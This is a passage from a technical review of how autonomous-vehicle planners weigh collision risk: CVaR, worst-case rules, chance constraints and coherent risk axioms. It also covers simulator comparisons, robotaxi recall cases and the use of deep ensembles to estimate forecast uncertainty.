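CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α)·∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ

Some papers label CVaR by the fraction left out, so 0.99 means the worst 1%. If the ego vehicle turns now, the worst 1% of outcomes includes the 0.68% that end in a collision and another 0.32% with zero cost, for an average cost of 6,800. The average is 192 for creeping and 8 for waiting, so the planner waits. CVaR depends only on the worst fraction, so a manoeuvre that saves half a minute in the other 99% of outcomes is rated no better.

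The worst-case rule minimises max Z, the highest possible cost. This is 10,000 for turning now, 10,002 for creeping and 8 for waiting, so the planner again waits. Because the rule ignores probability, it ranks creeping slightly below turning now, although creeping is about 36 times less likely to end in a crash.

In this example, CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes gives the same scores as expected cost with a collision penalty of 1,000,000 seconds. CVaR divides by α, which is 0.01 here, and so multiplies the original penalty by 100. It differs from expected cost with a higher penalty only when a manoeuvre's crash probability exceeds 1% or its crash-free outcomes vary in cost.

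This makes it harder to justify CVaR for a large fleet. Over a million such turns, creeping would cause about 190 collisions and 2 million seconds of delay. If collisions are converted into equivalent seconds of delay, the total is 3.9 million seconds, compared with 8 million for waiting. An operator who trusts both the probabilities and the conversion rate has no reason to wait, so CVaR is justified only if there is reason to doubt at least one of them.

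### The case for coherent risk measures

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, tried to settle which rules are reasonable by listing properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. They adapted the list from finance, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines for similar reasons. They imagined a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner put down a deposit, ρ(Z), to cover the costs, Z, that the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. Expressing costs in money is a convenient starting point, but money cannot make up for a death as it can for damage to a vehicle.

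Monotonicity is the least controversial of Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms. If the cost Z is no higher than Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). The mean-variance rule violates even this axiom. In their example, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. With β at 1, the first scores 3.75 and the second 3.44, so the robot picks the second, although its cost is higher in the first situation and the same in the other three.

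Translation invariance requires that adding a fixed cost c raise the risk score by exactly c, so ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. If cost is measured in seconds and every manoeuvre takes two seconds longer, every score rises by two and the ranking stays the same. Majumdar and Pavone's table lists only one axiom, law invariance, as satisfied by the mean-variance rule, but the rule also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a constant shifts the mean and leaves the variance unchanged.

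Under positive homogeneity, multiplying every cost by k multiplies the risk by k. Majumdar and Pavone defend this on the grounds that scaling the costs only changes their units, and the switch from seconds to minutes above shows what can happen without the axiom. But the axiom also applies when the outcomes themselves get worse. Someone may reasonably think a crash injuring forty people is more than forty times as bad as a crash injuring one. An engineer who agrees has to build the extra weight into the costs before applying the risk measure.

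Subadditivity requires that ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so the combined risk never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. VaR does not meet this requirement, and neither do chance constraints, since VaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 is equivalent to P(Z > 0) ≤ α. Suppose a car crosses two junctions with an independent 0.8% chance of a collision at each. Each crossing meets a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one collision is about 1.6%, which exceeds the limit.

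Majumdar and Pavone justify this axiom by arguing that a good risk measure should reward diversification, since one robot can make up for another's failure. They admit that the idea is unclear when a robot cannot perform the two parts of a task separately, such as a humanoid that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target. The costs of a single left turn are similar, because the car can't take the delay at one junction and the collision risk at another. The same doubt applies to comonotone additivity, which says that when two costs always rise and fall together, diversification doesn't reduce their combined risk, so it equals the sum of their separate risks.

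The last axiom, law invariance, gives the same risk to any two manoeuvres with the same distribution of costs, regardless of who gets hurt or whose fault it is. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) takes the view that fault should matter, and its planner gives less weight to risks to the road users who created them, for example by breaking traffic rules. A designer who shares that view can still accept law invariance, but again has to include fault in the costs first.

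Measures that satisfy the first four axioms are called coherent, and Majumdar and Pavone recommend the narrower class that satisfies all six. Every measure in that class is a weighted average of CVaRs, each taken over a different worst fraction of outcomes. The two extremes of the class are expected cost, which averages over all outcomes, and the worst case.

Majumdar and Pavone's strongest example against VaR compares two sets of costs, 1, 2 and 3 against 1, 1.99 and ten billion, each with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. At a level of 30%, VaR is 2 for the first set and 1.99 for the second, so a robot using VaR would choose the second set despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion. CVaR avoids this. However, Majumdar and Pavone accept that chance constraints are suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions. For a car, the example mainly shows the danger of treating every collision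 as the same event.

Another advantage of coherent measures is that each one equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, which can be treated as versions of the forecast altered within fixed bounds. For CVaR, these versions can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. At α = 1%, the worst version raises the probability of a collision from 0.68% to 68% for turning now and from 0.019% to 1.9% for creeping, which gives the figures of 6,800 and 192. CVaR therefore offers some protection against a wrong forecast, but it makes the same allowance for error whether the forecast is good or poor.

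*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that varies its allowance for forecast error with the scene. The system learns to drive by maximising the lowest expected reward over all distributions within a certain distance of the forecast. This distance grows with the entropy of the forecast of nearby drivers' intentions. But entropy measures how evenly the forecast is split, not how wrong it might be. If the forecast gives a single driver equal chances of doing either of two things, the formula allows for all of the probability being on the worse one, even if the forecast is exactly right. The formula makes almost no allowance for error in a confident forecast, even if that forecast is mistaken.

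Majumdar and Pavone add a requirement for decisions made in sequence, called time consistency, which rules out rejecting a plan now that is certain to be accepted later. Suppose a planner rejects any plan whose delay, averaged over the worst half of outcomes, exceeds 10 seconds. In one second the ego vehicle will see whether the oncoming car is signalling, and both possibilities are equally likely. If the car is signalling, the delay will be exactly 10 seconds. If it isn't, the delay will be 20 seconds with a probability of 25% and otherwise zero. The worst half averages 10 seconds in both cases, so the planner will accept the plan whatever the vehicle sees. But if the planner evaluates the plan now, the worst half consists of a 12.5% chance of 20 seconds and a 37.5% chance of 10, which averages 12.5 seconds, so it rejects the plan.

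The remedy is to assess risk one step at a time, applying the risk measure at each step to the risk calculated for the next. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this but concede that the result is harder to interpret. The method can also be extremely cautious, since taking the worst 1% at each of three steps can make the assessment depend on only one in a million possible futures.

The axioms rule out some bad measures but don't determine which of the remaining ones to use. Expected cost and the worst case both satisfy all six axioms, yet they lead to different choices about the left turn. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) ranks driving rules by importance and gives each its own risk measure and tolerance. It proves that any manoeuvre this method selects can be justified by a trade-off between rules, and the proof needs only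 one of the axioms, monotonicity.

In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, the choice of manoeuvre depends on how risk is measured. A car is travelling at 15 m/s, with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it holds its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that someone steps out and gets hit. If it slows gently, some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, and the chance of a collision rises to 1%, though at a lower speed. If severity is measured by the square of the impact speed, the expected severity is 0.225 for holding speed and 1.75 for slowing gently, so holding speed is better on average. The worst-case severities are 225 and 175 respectively, so slowing gently is better under a worst-case measure.

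The car could also brake hard or move a metre sideways, neither of which would lead to a collision in the example. Hard braking is uncomfortable and holds up traffic, while moving over breaks the lane-keeping rule. Holding speed is the best choice under a collision limit of 0.1%, and a stricter limit favours braking or moving over. Slowing gently is best only under some settings, such as a worst-case rule that tolerates a severity of 175 but not 225. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no manoeuvre is best under every reasonable measure.

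### Approximating the rules in real time

Planners use CVaR partly because it can make optimisation easier. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) points out that a chance constraint can make the planner's optimisation problem non-convex and too slow to solve, while CVaR offers a convex substitute, which has no false optima where a solver could get stuck. Let Z be the amount by which a manoeuvre breaches a safety margin, negative when there is room to spare. If CVaR_α(Z) is at most zero, the probability of a breach is at most α.

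A CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. If Z is Gaussian, a CVaR limit at the 5% level keeps the probability of a breach to about 2%. Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem with chance constraints in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*: a plan's actual risk may not be close to the permitted limit. They run several planners in parallel with different limits, estimate the risk of each resulting plan, and choose the least cautious plan whose estimated risk is below the threshold.

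A planner that works from sampled futures has to estimate CVaR by averaging the worst samples. *RCSP* (2026), a study of robot navigation, prefers this to using the single worst sample, which could let one outlier determine the robot's behaviour. But the two methods are identical when samples are so scarce that the worst fraction contains only one, as with the worst 1% of a hundred samples.

CVaR estimates can also be unreliable with larger batches. Suppose the planner in the left-turn example draws 1,000 futures per cycle and averages the worst ten. About 83% of batches contain no collision for creeping, so the estimated CVaR of creeping is 2 seconds and the planner creeps. A single collision in the batch raises the estimate to 1,002 seconds, and the planner waits. Because the samples change every cycle, the car would keep switching between creeping and waiting.

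*Sample-efficient risk-aware trajectory optimization leveraging maximum mean discrepancy* (Sharma, 2026) reports this kind of behaviour in the CARLA driving simulator. The CVaR estimate changed sharply from one planning step to the next, and the car often got stuck behind an obstacle and eventually hit it. Sharma's alternative, which measures the distance between the whole distribution of safety violations and a distribution with none, gave steadier estimates. However, the test used only two samples per estimate, and a CVaR estimate from two samples is little more than their average or the larger of the two.

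### A comparison in simulated traffic

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) compares the rules directly. It uses the same planner throughout, with forecasts from a neural network trained on about 160,000 recorded scenes, and changes only the rule for choosing between candidate plans. The tests were closed-loop and ran in the nuPlan simulator. In some, a pedestrian either ran across the road, so that the car had to slow down, or walked slowly, so that the car did better to speed up slightly and pass first. Others added more traffic or had a vehicle run a red light. Each scenario is scored from 0 to 100, and the score is zero if the car is at fault in a collision, makes too little progress or leaves the drivable area.

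| Rule | Running pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | Red-light runner | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| CVaR, middle setting | 68.3 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 | 86.5 | 79.4 |
| Collision limit of 0 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 78.7 | 81.6 |
| Collision limit of 0.1 | 71.3 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| Expected cost, mixed forecast | 74.2 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 86.6 |

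The pedestrian columns come from the tests without other traffic. The worst-case rule did best with the runner. It did by far the worst with the walker, because slowing down for someone still at the roadside gives them time to step in front of the car. The overall ranking depends on the mix of pedestrians, which the researchers chose. CVaR beats the worst-case rule with equal numbers of runners and walkers, but the order would reverse if more than about 68% of the pedestrians ran.

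The collision limits made almost no difference in the red-light tests. Zhao and Soatto suggest that the plans the limits ruled out already had a high expected cost, so the planner would have rejected them anyway. A limit of 0 means only that no sampled future contained a collision, and small batches of samples often miss rare behaviours.

Zhao and Soatto's method, in the last row, keeps expected cost but changes the forecast. Eight of every ten sampled futures come from a version of the network steered towards collisions with the plan under consideration, and the other two are ordinary. Zhao and Soatto argue that CVaR can give little or no weight to normal behaviour, while their mixture always gives it some. That is a fair objection to CVaR alone, but a score made up of 20% expected cost and 80% CVaR also keeps some weight on normal behaviour, and it satisfies all six axioms that Majumdar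 and Pavone recommend. Zhao and Soatto did not test such a score. Their method was also the only one with collision-seeking forecasts, so its lead may come more from the forecasts than from the rule.

In the simulator's standard benchmark, which contains few hostile road users, all the other planners scored between 91 and 92. The choice of rule seems to matter little in ordinary traffic but a great deal in rare, dangerous situations, where forecasts are also least reliable.

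### Who sets the price or the limit

Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that today the vehicle's designers mostly decide how to balance safety against progress. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles formally give part of this job to the manufacturer, which must define the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. In doing so, it must take into account accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the art. The approval authority then checks the manufacturer's safety case.

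Under the same rules, when some risk to human life is unavoidable, the software must not weigh people by personal characteristics or put the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of its occupants. Geisslinger and colleagues cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them above all else, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to shift risk onto people outside.

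The price of a collision has to be set outside the planner, and one possible basis is the value of people's time. If an hour is worth $20, the two prices in the left-turn example are about $56 and $560, less than many bumper repairs cost. Pricing even a minor collision at $5,000 makes it equivalent to 900,000 seconds of delay, and the planner waits. The example's collision probabilities are also much higher than a sensible driver would accept. Putting a price on injuries and deaths is much more contentious.

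Tingvall and Lie write in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* that when a society sets a risk level in advance, safety becomes a boundary condition of the road system rather than one economic factor among several in a cost-benefit model. This may suit people who dislike trading lives for shorter travel times, but someone still has to choose the level. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* proposes choosing the level by risk-benefit analysis, as regulators do when they approve medicines. Geisslinger and colleagues note that authorities already make such choices implicitly through speed limits and rules on safe distances.

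Turning a public target into a limit for one manoeuvre is also difficult. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that acceptance criteria take several forms, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or simply a positive balance of risk, and that these are hard to compare with the risk a particular system carries. If the limit were a crash risk of 0.001 per manoeuvre, a car that made ten turns a day at exactly that risk would crash about every 100 days. To keep it to one crash in ten years, the limit would have to be about 0.000027. The right figure depends on how often the car meets such situations and how close to the limit it usually drives, and a planner dealing with a single junction has no information about either.

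The limit on collision probability can vary with speed. *Safe Speed Control and Collision Probability Estimation Under Ego-Pose Uncertainty* (2020) tested limits that tighten as speed rises, on a car-like robot with a top speed of 4 m/s. The reasoning was that even a small collision probability matters at high speed. The permitted speed also changed more smoothly than under a constant limit, so the robot's motion was less jerky. A speed-dependent limit partly accounts for the severity of a collision, which a plain chance constraint ignores.

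### When no manoeuvre meets the limit

A hard limit on collision risk can rule out every available manoeuvre. In the left-turn example, waiting had no collision risk, but as *RADIUS* (2023) notes, another vehicle can run into a parked car. If a stationary ego vehicle has a 0.0002 chance of being hit from behind, a limit of 0.0001 rules out all three manoeuvres. *RADIUS* limits only the risk that the ego vehicle runs into something, so a stopped car always complies. However, this ignores the risk of being hit from behind, even when the ego vehicle causes it by stopping somewhere dangerous.

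The problem is worse when the car is already in danger, because the choice of manoeuvre then matters more. If the oncoming car accelerates when the autonomous car is halfway across the junction, continuing, stopping and swerving may each carry a collision risk of several per cent. A planner that can only reject manoeuvres as too risky has no way to choose between them.

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sorts trajectories into four levels of validity and always picks from the best level available, so it can exceed the maximum acceptable risk only when every alternative does. It then ignores progress and comfort and minimises risk alone. This is sensible in an emergency, but it makes the planner's behaviour change abruptly near the limit. If the best trajectory's risk rises from just below the maximum to just above it, the planner stops taking delay into account, and the car may brake hard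 because of a tiny change in the forecast.

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lets CVaR exceed its limit of zero by a slack amount, because requiring zero risk at every step may leave the controller with no solution. It penalises the slack and caps it, so the designer has to choose both a limit and how heavily to penalise any excess. The cap is still a hard limit, and the planner needs a further fallback for when every manoeuvre exceeds it.

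## Uncertainty about the prediction model, and deep ensembles

So far the planner has taken its forecast as given. In the left-turn example, it relied on a 1% probability that the oncoming car would accelerate. But the 1% is the output of a neural network, which may be wrong, especially in scenes unlike those in its training data.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the usual distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the model and can be reduced with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which concerns the outcome and cannot. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 recorded cars turned off at one kind of junction, and one of only five recorded cars did at another. A network could output 20% for both, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 19% to 21% at the first and about 0.5% to 72% at the second. The 20%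 expresses uncertainty about what the next car will do, but not about whether 20% is the right rate.

### A hidden indicator

Engineers usually treat a driver's unknown intention as aleatoric. Suppose the prediction network receives only positions and speeds, and 70% of the cars that approach a junction in a certain way turn off. More recordings will make the 70% estimate more accurate, but they won't show which cars will turn off. If engineers add a camera image that shows the indicator, most of this uncertainty disappears, although drivers behave as before. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in machine learning generally. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs and, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes, a given class of model.

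Adding the turn indicator as an input can increase epistemic uncertainty. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives an example in which a second feature separates two classes that previously overlapped. This lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the same data now cover a smaller share of the feature space. Similarly, a network that receives the indicator has to learn about cars that signal and then drive straight on, and it may have few recordings of them.

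Now suppose a van blocks the camera's view of the indicator. More training data won't help here, but creeping forward half a metre might reduce the planner's uncertainty.

### Mispredicted vehicles in US recalls

An unfamiliar vehicle is the standard example of epistemic uncertainty, and robotaxi companies have reported cases to the US road safety regulator. In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then blocked the view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software wrongly predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage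 to the car and no injuries. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles. The car lacked information, as with the hidden indicator, but it might have braked sooner if its forecast had allowed for the possibility that the front section had stopped.

In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how one of the company's cars came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo (2024) said in a public statement that its software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The company recalled the software in 444 vehicles.

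The distinction matters because an error in the model can recur in every car that runs the same software, as the second collision shows. If the first collision had been bad luck with an erratic driver, the next car would probably have passed safely.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns an ordinary car that creeps out of a driveway and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, Zoox's software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas in April 2025, without injuries, and the company recalled the software in 270 vehicles. None of the three filings gives the predicted probabilities or indicates whether the software separately measured uncertainty about its model.

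### How a deep ensemble works

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks whose disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in 2017. Engineers create several networks with the same structure and give each one different random starting weights. They train each network separately on the recordings, usually by maximum likelihood, so that it outputs both an expected position and a variance. On the road, every network receives the same scene, and the software compares their forecasts. (The networks can also score the ego vehicle's own trajectories, as in robust imitative planning.)

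The method works because many different sets of weights let a large network fit the recordings about equally well, and the random starting weights affect which set training arrives at. The loss pushes all the networks towards similar forecasts in familiar scenes, but nothing in it makes their forecasts match in a scene unlike any in the data.

Shao and colleagues add variety by bootstrapping, which means training each network on recordings drawn at random with replacement. If each draw is as large as the original dataset, a network misses about 37% of the recordings. When a scene appears in only one recording, about a third of the networks never train on it, so the networks are more likely to disagree about it. However, each network learns from fewer distinct scenes.

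Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, set out how to combine the forecasts. If network i predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², an ensemble of M networks has the mean and total variance

μ* = (1/M)·Σ μᵢ

σ*² = (1/M)·Σ σᵢ² + (1/M)·Σ (μᵢ − μ*)²

The first term of the total variance, the mean of the networks' variances, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the variance of the networks' means, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

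Suppose three networks predict that a pedestrian will walk 3, 4 and 8 metres in the next few seconds, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2 metres. The ensemble's mean is 5 metres. The mean of the variances is (1 + 1 + 4)/3, or 2, and the variance of the means is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or 4.7. The ensemble's variance is the sum of the two, 6.7, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6 metres.

In another scene, all three networks might predict 5 metres with a standard deviation of 2.6 metres. If the software merges each scene's forecasts into one Gaussian, the planner receives the same mean and variance in both scenes. The merged forecast therefore doesn't show that most of the variance in the first scene comes from disagreement between the networks, which may mean that the scene is unfamiliar.

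### A planner with merged forecasts

Nayak and Eskandarian merged forecasts from three networks and gave them to a planner. In their simulation, a robot had 30 seconds to reach a goal among 20 pedestrians following recorded paths. The networks used each pedestrian's last eight positions, 0.4 seconds apart, to predict the next twelve. The researchers compared three ways of turning the forecasts into a constraint on the robot.

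The hard constraint kept the robot out of a circle around each pedestrian's expected position. The radius allowed for both bodies plus one standard deviation of the forecast in its widest direction. Despite its name, the constraint doesn't rule out a collision, because a circle of one standard deviation contains only 39% of a round Gaussian distribution. The chance constraint limited the probability of colliding with each pedestrian. The last option, a control barrier function, used the same circle as the hard constraint but also limited how much of its clearance the robot could use up in one step. With a limit of 20%, for example, a robot with 5 metres to spare must still have at least 4 metres after the next step.

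| Constraint | Path length | Time | Closest distance | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 38.1 m | 20.0 s | 0.81 m | 5 of 5 |
| Chance | 19.4 m | 21.6 s | 2.25 m | 3 of 5 |
| Control barrier function | 16.8 m | 10.8 s | 1.03 m | 5 of 5 |

Nayak and Eskandarian conclude that the chance constraint and the barrier function both outperformed the hard constraint on time, path length and distance. But in their results, the chance constraint was slower than the hard constraint and failed in two of its five runs. The barrier function did well on every measure, but five runs are too few for a firm conclusion.

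In a separate comparison, the robot hit a pedestrian when the planner received only expected positions, and stayed 0.92 metres away when it also received the variance. The researchers then filmed people walking in a corridor 3 metres wide, to test the system on pedestrians from outside the training data. With two pedestrians in the corridor, the chance constraint let the robot come within 0.18 metres of a pedestrian, less than the 0.2 metres that counted as safe in the main simulation.

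These results are some evidence for giving a planner the variance of a forecast, but hardly any for using an ensemble. Nayak and Eskandarian didn't compare the ensemble with one network that outputs its own variance. They also didn't report whether the three networks' forecasts differed more in the corridor, which would have shown whether such differences identify unfamiliar pedestrians.

### The left turn with three forecasts

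The planner can also keep the networks' forecasts separate, as Shao and colleagues do. Suppose three networks put the probability that the oncoming car accelerates at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. All three give it a 9% chance of driving on steadily and assign the remaining probability to turning off. If a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 seconds, creeping forward has the following penalties.

| Probability of acceleration | Collision probability when creeping | Expected cost of creeping | Expected cost of waiting |
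|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 3.0 s | 8 s |
| 1% | 0.00019 | 3.9 s | 8 s |
| 10% | 0.00109 | 12.9 s | 8 s |
| Average of the three | 0.00046 | 6.6 s | 8 s |

A planner that averages the networks creeps, while one that goes by the most pessimistic network waits.

Disagreement among the networks doesn't itself affect the averaging planner, which would compute the same costs if all three had predicted a 3.7% probability of acceleration, their average. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly observe that when an agent is forced to decide, the source of its uncertainty might be irrelevant.

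Disagreement among the networks matters more to a fleet operator. Over a million such turns, the average forecast implies about 460 collisions from creeping. If all the networks had given 3.7% and were right, the total would be close to 460. But if only one of the three networks above is right, the total will be about 100, 190 or 1,090, depending on which one, and making more turns won't bring the collision rate closer to the average forecast.

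The variance split makes the disagreement look minor. If acceleration is treated as a yes-or-no event, the variance of the three probabilities is only about 6% of the total variance, although they differ by a factor of 100 and lead to opposite choices. Creeping and waiting are equally good when the probability of acceleration is 5.1%, so disagreement affects the choice only if the networks' probabilities fall on different sides of that value.

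### Why the networks can agree and all be wrong

An ensemble measures how far its networks are from one another, which is only part of how far they are from the truth. If y is the true position, then

(1/M)·Σ (μᵢ − y)² = (μ* − y)² + (1/M)·Σ (μᵢ − μ*)²

The left side is the networks' average squared error. The last term is their disagreement, and (μ* − y)² is the error they share, which we cannot detect by comparing their predictions. If three networks predict that a pedestrian will walk 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 metres and the pedestrian walks 9 metres, the disagreement is 0.007 and the shared error is 16. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) likewise separates variance from a bias term, which depends on an external standard.

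The networks can easily share errors because they have the same recordings, inputs, structure and loss. If nearly every vehicle in the recordings moves in the direction it faces, all the networks may learn this pattern and apply it to a pickup that a tow truck is pulling backwards. If the tracking software wrongly reports that the hidden front of a bus is still moving, every network receives the same wrong input. Different random starting weights fix neither problem. Networks with different structures or sensor inputs might share fewer errors, but they would still have no examples of something that nobody has recorded.

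### Whether the two kinds can be separated

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the standard way of measuring it. The argument also applies to driving. Suppose a company has recorded traffic in one city, where drivers never flash their headlights, and plans to expand to another. In the second city, a flash always has the same meaning, either "go ahead" or "I'm coming through", and the company considers the two equally likely.

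The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the amount that would vanish if the company knew the hidden fact, here the local convention. All of the uncertainty would vanish, so all of it counts as epistemic. The standard definition, however, counts uncertainty as epistemic only if more training data would remove it. Another million recordings from the first city would remove none, so by this definition none of it is epistemic, even though a single encounter in the second city would reveal the convention. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from somewhere else would reduce.

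A small overlap between the two sources of data makes little difference. Young shows that if a fraction η of the data comes from the relevant situation, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/η. If one recording in a million shows a vehicle under tow at an odd angle, a set of 100,000 recordings has about a 10% chance of including at least one.

Young also tested ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem. In driving terms, it's as if the networks trained on many simulated cities, half with each convention, where drivers followed the local convention 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty was constant at 0.368 nats (a unit of information), but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. Every network had learned that a flash means "go ahead" half the time, which is the best available forecast for an unknown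 city. A planner that relied on this forecast would have been suitably careful, but one that used disagreement between the networks to detect unfamiliar conditions would have had no warning.

The opposite can happen when the data don't fully determine a network's weights. For a linear model with more parameters than data points, Young proves that the ensemble's variance is proportional to the variance of the random starting weights. Doubling the standard deviation of these weights therefore quadruples the measured epistemic uncertainty, even if nothing about the road has changed. Young argues that practical ensembles fall between the two cases. Disagreement among an ensemble's members may still help to rank scenes from more to less familiar, but a given amount of disagreement doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of uncertainty.

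Experiments also suggest that the usual estimators do not cleanly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones did. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly.

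Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace much of the trouble to the use of two words for a larger number of different quantities. They suggest starting from the decision instead. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

h = min over actions a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

Here z is the unknown outcome and ℓ is the loss. The reducible part is how much h should fall with more data.

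In the left turn with three forecasts, the best action is creeping, with an expected cost of 6.6 seconds. Suppose new data would reveal which network is right, and each is equally likely to be. The best action would then have an expected cost of 3.0, 3.9 or 8 seconds, depending on the network. These average 5.0, so the data would reduce the expected cost by about 1.6 seconds per turn. If the highest forecast had been 3% instead of 10%, creeping would be the best action under every network, and the data would not reduce the cost at all. A company can use such estimates to decide which recordings to collect first. However, the 1.6 seconds is calculated from the model's own probabilities, which Bickford Smith and colleagues stress may not match reality, and it will be wrong if all three networks are wrong.

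### Dropout and single-network methods

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much training, memory and computation as a single network, although the networks can run in parallel. Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network. It makes several forecasts, each with a different random selection of the network's units switched off, and uses their spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The method saves training and memory, but each forecast still needs its own run of the network.

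*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) compared a deep ensemble with dropout on German motorway traffic, predicting five seconds ahead. The average displacement error was 0.44 metres for the ensemble, 0.54 for dropout and 0.56 for the network without either. But the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were no better at indicating which forecasts would be wrong. The correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.33 for the ensemble and 0.34 for dropout, so either estimate accounts for only about 11% of the variation in error. Dropout also had a slightly better likelihood score. All the scenes came from one set of motorway recordings, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be better at flagging an unfamiliar scene.

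Some faster methods estimate only aleatoric uncertainty. Diffusion models generate trajectories by gradually removing random noise, and estimating the spread of their forecasts can take hundreds of samples, which is too slow for a robot in motion. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) trains a small additional network to estimate the spread around each predicted trajectory in one pass. A planner can then use a slow model in real time, but the estimate doesn't indicate whether the model is right.

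*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (Manas, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with a single network. SHIFT replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as a scene gets further from the training data. This distance is measured in the network's internal representation, so the method limits how much the earlier layers can distort distances. Otherwise, they might place an unfamiliar scene close to familiar ones. A separate part of the last layer estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

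A forecast took 7.4 milliseconds, compared with 5.6 for the plain network. Running three plain networks in turn would take about 17. Manas and colleagues also trained SHIFT in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Its average error there was 4.48 metres, compared with 4.65 for a simpler single-network method that had learned similar traffic rules, but the likelihood scores were practically equal. When the methods were trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, SHIFT was better on both measures. These scores measure the forecast as a whole, so they don't show whether the epistemic estimate rose in the unfamiliar city. Manas and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with a deep ensemble, so their results don't show whether the faster method is less reliable, or by how much.

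## Robust imitative planning: the method of Filos and colleagues

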